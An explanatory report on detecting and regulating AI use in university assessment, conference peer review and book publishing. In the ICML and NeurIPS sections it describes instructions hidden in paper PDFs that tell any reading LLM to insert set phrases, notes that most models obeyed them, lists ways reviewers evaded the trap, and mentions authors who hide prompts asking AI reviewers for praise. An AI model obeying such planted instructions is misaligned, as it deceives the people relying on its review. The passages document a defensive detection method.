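England's university regulator, the Office for Students, now leans towards supervised assessment. Its report *Making AI work for students* (2026) draws on research it did between June and September 2026 with Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching. The researchers gathered the views of 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions through round tables, workshops and interviews. They found that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without showing the knowledge it is meant to test, and that universities usually can't establish conclusively whether a student kept to the rules. They also judged that detectors do not identify AI use consistently. In *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, McVitty (2026) sums up the finding by calling detection "a dead-end strategy".

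The research recorded opinions and experiences, and did not measure how often students cheat or go undetected. Its participants also came from institutions and groups that were willing to talk about AI. But its conclusion about unsupervised exams is consistent with what the Reading markers missed in 2023. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), written by staff of the two organisations, reports that students were also frustrated that their universities seemed unable to tell human work from AI work.

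The Office for Students concludes that assessments designed to keep AI out will often be the most effective. Some coverage described this as a return to the exam hall, and Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) says that the regulator urged universities to consider closed-book exams. The regulator's own list also includes presentations, performances and practical work. The key feature is that somebody watches the student do the work, and nobody supervised the exams that the Reading scripts were written for.

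Supervision works against concealment because it limits access to AI, so no one has to spot traces of it afterwards. A humanizer is useless to someone writing by hand without a phone. Students can still smuggle in a device, but an invigilator can find it, and it can be used as physical evidence at a hearing. Supervision also protects honest students, who don't have to prove afterwards that the work is their own.

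The weakness of in-person exams is that they test different skills from coursework. A three-hour exam cannot test whether a student can survey a literature, run an experiment or rebuild an argument over six weeks. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), one provost called a return to in-person exams "the worst thing we could do" and a poor test of students' skills. Rust (2026) argues in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* that protecting the integrity of assessment does not require scrapping coursework. Coursework can still teach people to write even when its marks are weak evidence of who did the writing. A university could keep coursework for practice and feedback and base most of the grade on supervised work, though some students would then put less effort into coursework.

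Supervision is also expensive and hard to arrange for distance learners, and universities have to adapt it for disabled students. McVitty notes that most institutions are redesigning their teaching with little money, and would have found practical examples more useful than another statement of the goal.

### Assignments that permit AI

Students have much less reason to hide their use of AI if the teacher allows it, but a rule that allows only some uses is hard to enforce. Jisc (2025), the British agency for technology in education, discusses a widely used scale by Perkins and colleagues with five levels of permission. At one level a student may use AI to plan an essay, and at another to help draft and refine it. No detector can reliably tell a student who used AI only for planning from one who also drafted with it and then reworded the result, so a teacher who allows only planning has to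 trust students to stop there.

The University of Bath avoids the problem by using two kinds of assessment, according to Fleming and Harrison-Graves. Students do the first kind in a closed environment without AI. Staff design the second kind on the assumption that students will use AI, so there is no limit on its use that students could secretly break. Washington State recommends a similar scheme from the University of Sydney to its instructors. The second kind can't show what a student can do alone, so a degree needs enough of the first kind to cover the skills graduates must have without help.

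Asking students to declare AI use helps less than it seems to. McVitty reports that students told the English researchers they were anxious about declaring their own use and suspected that classmates were gaining from theirs. They have some reason to worry, since Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowers trust even when the help was minor. If declaring AI use can lower a grade and hiding it rarely does, honest students are at a disadvantage. A declaration works better when it cannot affect the grade, for instance when the teacher uses it only to discuss how the student worked.

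Unclear rules make the problem worse. The Office for Students found that students are often unsure whether and how they may use AI in assessed work. In American state schools, only 18% of teachers surveyed in spring 2025 said their school had specific policies or guidelines on AI, according to Token Runner. *What UK university AI policies actually do* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, found publicly accessible AI policies at 96 of 163 institutions. Some of the others keep their policies behind a login, so students can read them but applicants cannot.

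Open assignments also need to ask for something that a chatbot does not do well by itself. In the NCFE study, the tasks that held up best were those written for a particular audience, based on the learner's own observation, or reflecting on practical work. These need facts that only the student has. A student can still type those facts into a chatbot and ask for a polished account, which may be acceptable where AI is allowed. The teacher can then mark whether the observations are accurate and whether the conclusions follow from them.

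## Judging papers, peer reviews and manuscripts

Editors and conference organisers can't watch authors write. They judge finished texts, often by people they have never met, and their reviewers work alone. In 2026 two large machine-learning conferences took opposite approaches to this problem. One allowed AI if people disclosed it, and looked for bad work. The other banned AI for some reviewers and hid a trap in the papers they reviewed. The trap gave much stronger evidence against the reviewers it caught, but nobody knows how many it missed. Book publishers have nothing comparable, and several accusations against writers this year have ended without anyone establishing who or what wrote the text.

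### Looking for bad reviews at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and made decisions on 13,763 of them, using 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. Authors and reviewers could use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Reviewers could have AI fix their spelling and grammar, but those who let it write the whole review risked breaching the conference's code of ethics.

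ICLR publishes its reviews, and after complaints that some read as if a chatbot had written them, one researcher offered a bounty for an analysis. Emi (2025) responded with *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, using a detector from Pangram Labs, which Emi co-founded. The detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. It found less AI text in the papers, classing 61% of them as mostly human-written.

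These are a vendor's figures, but Emi ran a sensible check on reviews for the 2022 conference, which predate ChatGPT. The detector flagged none of them as fully AI-generated, so false positives probably account for little of the 21%. It is less clear whether the opinions in the flagged reviews are the reviewers' own. A reviewer who read the paper, made notes and had a chatbot turn them into paragraphs could be put in the same category as one who uploaded the paper and pasted in the chatbot's answer.

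Emi argues that many reviewers let AI judge papers for them, citing the higher scores in reviews with more AI text. If AI had only reworded reviewers' opinions, the average scores should have matched. This assumes that reviewers who use AI would otherwise score papers like everyone else, but reviewers in a hurry may be lenient with or without a chatbot.

ICLR's organisers used detectors more cautiously. In November 2025 they said they would use them to choose what people should check, and would act against a paper only on concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. They then ran two detectors on every review and emailed area chairs, the researchers who each oversee a batch of papers, only about reviews that both detectors flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs were to treat the flag as one aspect of a review's quality, much as they would treat a review that was far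 too short. Reviewers who repeatedly write poor reviews are removed from the reviewer pool.

Under this system a wrong flag does little harm to an honest reviewer, because an area chair who reads a thoughtful review can ignore the flag. The system is also lenient toward a reviewer who did no work but submitted something plausible. According to Emi, AI reviews are longer than human ones and often make safe requests, such as one more experiment or a bigger test set, which a busy area chair could mistake for diligence.

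### Invented references

ICLR had firmer evidence against papers that cited publications that don't exist. Its software extracted the references from each submission and looked for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, such as when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and the programme chairs checked them all again. At least three people looked at each paper. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let its authors appeal. It rejected 779 submissions, about 4%, for breaking its rules, some of them because of invented references.

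A humanizer can change a paper's wording but cannot make a missing publication exist, so an author who wants to pass the check has to find a real source, which is what ICLR wants. As with student essays, a false reference does not show that AI wrote the work, but ICLR did not need to know whether it had. A real reference may still fail to support the claim beside it, and only a reader who opens the source will notice.

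### Hidden phrases at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies on LLM use for its 2026 reviewers. Policy A banned LLMs, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spell-checkers. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper or write the review. Authors could insist on Policy A. The organisers placed reviewers under Policy A only if they had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. They also kept the option of assigning some reviewers' policies at random and comparing the scores, which would be better evidence of how AI affects reviewers' judgement than Emi's correlation.

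The organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how they enforced the ban:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random.
3. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review.
4. They looked for the phrases in reviews written under Policy A, and a person inspected every match.

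They found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all the conference's reviews, by 506 reviewers. Many ICML reviewers serve in return for having their own papers considered, as 398 of these 506 did. The organisers rejected the 497 papers tied to those 398, about 2% of all submissions. They also deleted the flagged reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. The rejections also penalised the reviewers' co-authors, some of whom had broken no rule.

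### Why false flags are so rare and misses unknown

The phrase test's false positive rate, like a watermark's, does not depend on how people write, because the organisers drew the phrases at random and a reviewer who never gave the PDF to an AI system had no reason to use them. If an honest review happens to contain ten phrases from the dictionary, they form 45 pairs. The dictionary's 170,000 phrases form about 14 billion, so the chance that this paper's pair is among the 45 is about one in 320 million. The chance is the same even if the ten phrases are common ones.

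The next table compares this with ordinary detectors, assuming the ban covered 30,000 honest reviews. That number and the ten phrases are invented for the example.

| Test | Chance of flagging one honest review | Wrong flags expected in 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector with a 1% false positive rate | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Detector with the 0.01% rate that Pangram Labs gives for its own | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
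| Two hidden phrases | about 1 in 320 million | about 0.0001 |

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the actual chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban was 0.0001. With a chance that low, almost every flag would be right even if only one review in 1,000 had broken the ban.

The figure accounts only for coincidental matches. A reviewer who noticed the hidden text and quoted it in a complaint would also produce a match, so a person had to read each matching review. A match also does not show how much of a review the AI wrote or whose opinion it gives. The organisers did not need to know this, because these reviewers had agreed not to use AI at all. The same match would prove little under Policy B, which let reviewers show the paper to an LLM and have it polish their text.

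Nobody knows how many rule-breakers the trap missed, because there were several ways to escape it. The trap was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. A reviewer could delete the hidden instruction or reword the answer. Some models also ignored the instruction, though most followed it more than 80% of the time in the organisers' tests. Agarwal and colleagues say the method is not hard to circumvent and may catch only the most careless users.

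The estimate of how many reviews broke the rule depends heavily on how many reviewers left the phrases in place. Suppose every rule-breaker gave the PDF to a model that followed the instructions in it 80% of the time. If a quarter of them then pasted the answer unchanged, the trap caught 20% of the offending reviews, and the 795 it caught imply a total of nearly 4,000. If three quarters did, the total is about 1,300. Reviewers who used AI without showing it the PDF would add to either total. Comparing the 1% at ICML with the 21% at ICLR therefore can't show that a ban works. ICML looked for one careless habit among people who had accepted a ban, while Emi scanned everyone's reviews for AI wording of any kind.

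NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 papers, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). One reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same hidden text in all four papers she had to assess. Its phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write unprompted. If NeurIPS relied on a few stock phrases like that, ICML's guarantee would not apply. The committee declined to discuss details, saying that would make the method less effective.

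The trap also put honest authors at risk. Sören Auer, another reviewer, saw the instructions after converting a PDF to a Word file and at first rejected the paper, assuming that its authors had planted them. This was a reasonable guess, since some authors do hide instructions asking AI reviewers for praise. Auer withdrew the objection after finding the same thing in a second paper, and the committee told reviewers who wrote in not to penalise anyone. Auer argues that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust peer review needs. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of pasted reviews. The method is easier to defend at ICML, where the affected reviewers had accepted the ban and could have read about the trap.

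### Accusations in publishing

Publishers usually face the question of AI use after someone has made a public accusation. Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and Hachette planned to release it in the United States in May 2026. Readers began to say that AI had written it. In March the New York Times showed Hachette evidence for this, and a day later the publisher dropped the book, citing a thorough review (The Washington Times, 2026). Ballard told the New York Times that the writing was original, but mentioned a friend's part in the editing. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) quotes a blogger's complaint that Hachette cancelled Ballard "without a chance to defend herself".

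Publishers care whether a book is AI-generated partly because of contracts. According to *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, advice from the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, a publisher may be able to end the agreement if a book contains more than a minimal amount of undisclosed AI-generated text. An entirely AI-generated plot may also breach the contract. The book's quality makes no difference. An author may not know that an editor or friend ran the manuscript through a chatbot, so it is worth asking anyone who worked on it before the contract is signed.

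Other institutions have backed the writer. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* describes a Commonwealth prize story that Pangram flagged. Granta, which published the story, and the Commonwealth Foundation both stood by it, noting that detectors are imperfect, though the foundation said it was reviewing its selection process. Neither their decision nor Hachette's shows whether a person or AI wrote the text in question.

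Running the detector again may not settle a dispute over whether a text is AI-generated. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth writes that a paper using Pangram flagged three Wall Street Journal opinion pieces as AI-generated. The journalist James Taranto then ran the same articles through Pangram's website.

| Writer | Label in the researchers' database | Result on the website |
|---|---|---|
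| Blum | mixed | 100% human |
| Saphier | mixed | 100% AI |
| Spencer | AI | 44% AI, 56% human |

This is a strong reason not to name an individual on the basis of one scan. Taranto thinks it discredits any accusation based on Pangram, but that goes too far, because the company may have updated the detector between the two tests, and the detector's results on large collections of text are good. Two of the writers gave Taranto their side. Spencer denied using AI at all, and Blum reported using ChatGPT to check grammar without pasting in its output.

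Detectors also differ in how often they mistake human writing for AI output. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that the Authors Guild ran five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022. Pangram and Grammarly flagged none, while Sidekicker called all ten mostly AI-generated. Ten articles are too few to prove Pangram and Grammarly safe, but enough to rule out Sidekicker.

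Some writers say that a false flag cost them work. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, whose prospective client wrote that several detectors had flagged her sample. McGraw says she wrote every word. The client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit. Because of the flag, McGraw now avoids dashes and sometimes leaves out commas.

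Monthly submissions to the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* rose from about 1,100 in 2021 to twice that in February 2023, when its editor, Neil Clarke, had to close it temporarily to new stories. Clarke doesn't screen with detectors but thinks they could help swamped editors who check the results. Clarke also thinks suspect submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". This protects writers' reputations, and editors don't need proof to turn down a story. But it doesn't help someone in McGraw's position, because a writer who gets an ordinary rejection never learns of the suspicion and so can't answer it.

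### What readers suspect

Some Amazon reviewers raise the same suspicion about books. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories, and only 4.4% suggested that AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI, and the next highest was 5.7%, for gardening books. Readers of a book about chatbots may already have AI in mind when the writing disappoints them, or more of these books may really be AI-generated. The reviews cannot show which explanation is right.

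The reviews contain two kinds of suspicion that an editor should treat differently. Some reviewers use "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic prose, which is a criticism of quality. Others independently cite checkable evidence about the same book, such as an author who doesn't seem to exist or chatbot replies left in the text. This second kind was concentrated in reviews of a few self-published books on generative AI. It may not show in a book's star rating. The book that drew the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship.

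The newsletter platform Substack now offers readers an AI detector through a partnership with Pangram. In 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt*, a writer named Illingworth objects that scoring a text starts from suspicion and leaves no room for dialogue. Illingworth prefers another new Substack feature, which lets authors explain how they use AI. Substack says the tools are meant to inform readers and don't affect how easily people find a newsletter. But a reader who has only a score is in a worse position than ICLR's area chairs, who could compare the flag with the paper under review.

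### Judging the work instead of its origin

An editor can check references, ask for data, rerun an analysis and test an argument without knowing who wrote the text. These checks catch the same faults in human and AI work, and they don't penalise anyone for an unusual style. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász similarly holds that the goal of research is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries.

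The practical objection is that writing a text can now take far less time than checking it. The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi quotes, points out that judging whether an AI review is any good takes as much work as reviewing the paper. If reviewers can submit such reviews freely, Imas expects them to crowd out human judgement within a few rounds, because they are so much easier to produce. An editor with 20 submissions can judge them on content alone, but one with 2,000 needs a way to decide what to read first. A detector can help with that, provided that an honest author whose work is flagged loses only a place in the queue.

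Some misconduct also leaves no trace in the content, and the clearest case is sharing an unpublished paper with an LLM without permission. ICML let authors refuse to have their papers fed to an LLM, and NeurIPS bans reviewers from uploading papers because doing so breaches confidentiality. A reviewer who breaks these rules may still write an accurate and helpful review.

Effort is harder to assess. In CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), Max Spero, who runs Pangram Labs, asks, "If you’re not going to bother writing your newsletter ..." But a reader can learn from a text however little work the author did. Effort matters more when the reader relies on it as evidence. A long, detailed review used to show that somebody had read the paper closely, and Emi argues that it now often means nobody did. Many authors also ask a chatbot for criticism before they submit, so an AI review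 repeats what they already know. Emi suggests that conferences could put an openly labelled AI review beside the human ones to show whether the people had added anything.

Credit for a paper also depends on how it was produced. On the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lance Fortnow imagines writing a paper with a student by email, sharing the effort equally, and then discovering that the student had mostly passed on ChatGPT's replies. He would remove the student as an author but would feel odd publishing alone. The paper is the same before and after the discovery, so examining its content could not settle who deserves credit.

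### Disclosure in mathematics

Disclosing AI use is becoming normal in mathematics, even though mathematicians can check a proof without knowing who found it. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, with 6% crediting it with a substantial contribution to the research.

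For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read every new paper in classical analysis and representation theory during one week in September.

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

Older studies elsewhere found much less disclosure. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* (Caparelli Piochi) lists one that estimated that 9–16% of computer science papers from 2023–2024 used AI, while under 3% disclosed it. In a survey of 416 researchers, 37% had used AI for manuscripts and 14% had reported it. Mathematicians may be more open because a correct proof is just as good if AI helped, whereas readers of other kinds of writing tend to trust an author less after a disclosure. Part of the rise in disclosures must also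 come from greater AI use, and counting statements can't separate that from greater openness.

As long as AI statements are optional, the authors may have left one out because they used no AI, because they didn't think their use worth mentioning, or because they are hiding it. De Bie contacted everyone who wrote the 152 papers, about 300 people, and had received 33 replies when the article appeared. Several promised to add a statement, and some refused on principle to name the model they had used. De Bie asks authors who used no AI to say so too. Springer has told the board of De Bie's journal that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. Authors who hide AI use will then have to make a false statement, which is a clearer offence than silence. Editors will still need evidence that the statement is false.

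A vague statement about AI use is not much better than none. De Bie points out that "proofreading" could mean correcting the English or checking the proofs. De Bie recommends naming the model, the theorem or section it worked on, and whether it explored ideas, proved results or reviewed them. A referee can use that to decide which steps to check hardest. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, calls for journals and conferences to require detailed statements. The essay's own statement says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped find and check facts, recall words and compile the bibliography, and that a human did all the writing.

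Disclosing AI use has not settled who deserves credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, states that authors are human. *Quick clarification on authorship*, in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, reports that some mathematicians declined to sign because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof may deserve authorship. It defends the declaration's position as a political choice, not a logical deduction. A detailed disclosure statement is useful to both sides because it records what the AI did and lets readers judge whether that counts as authorship.
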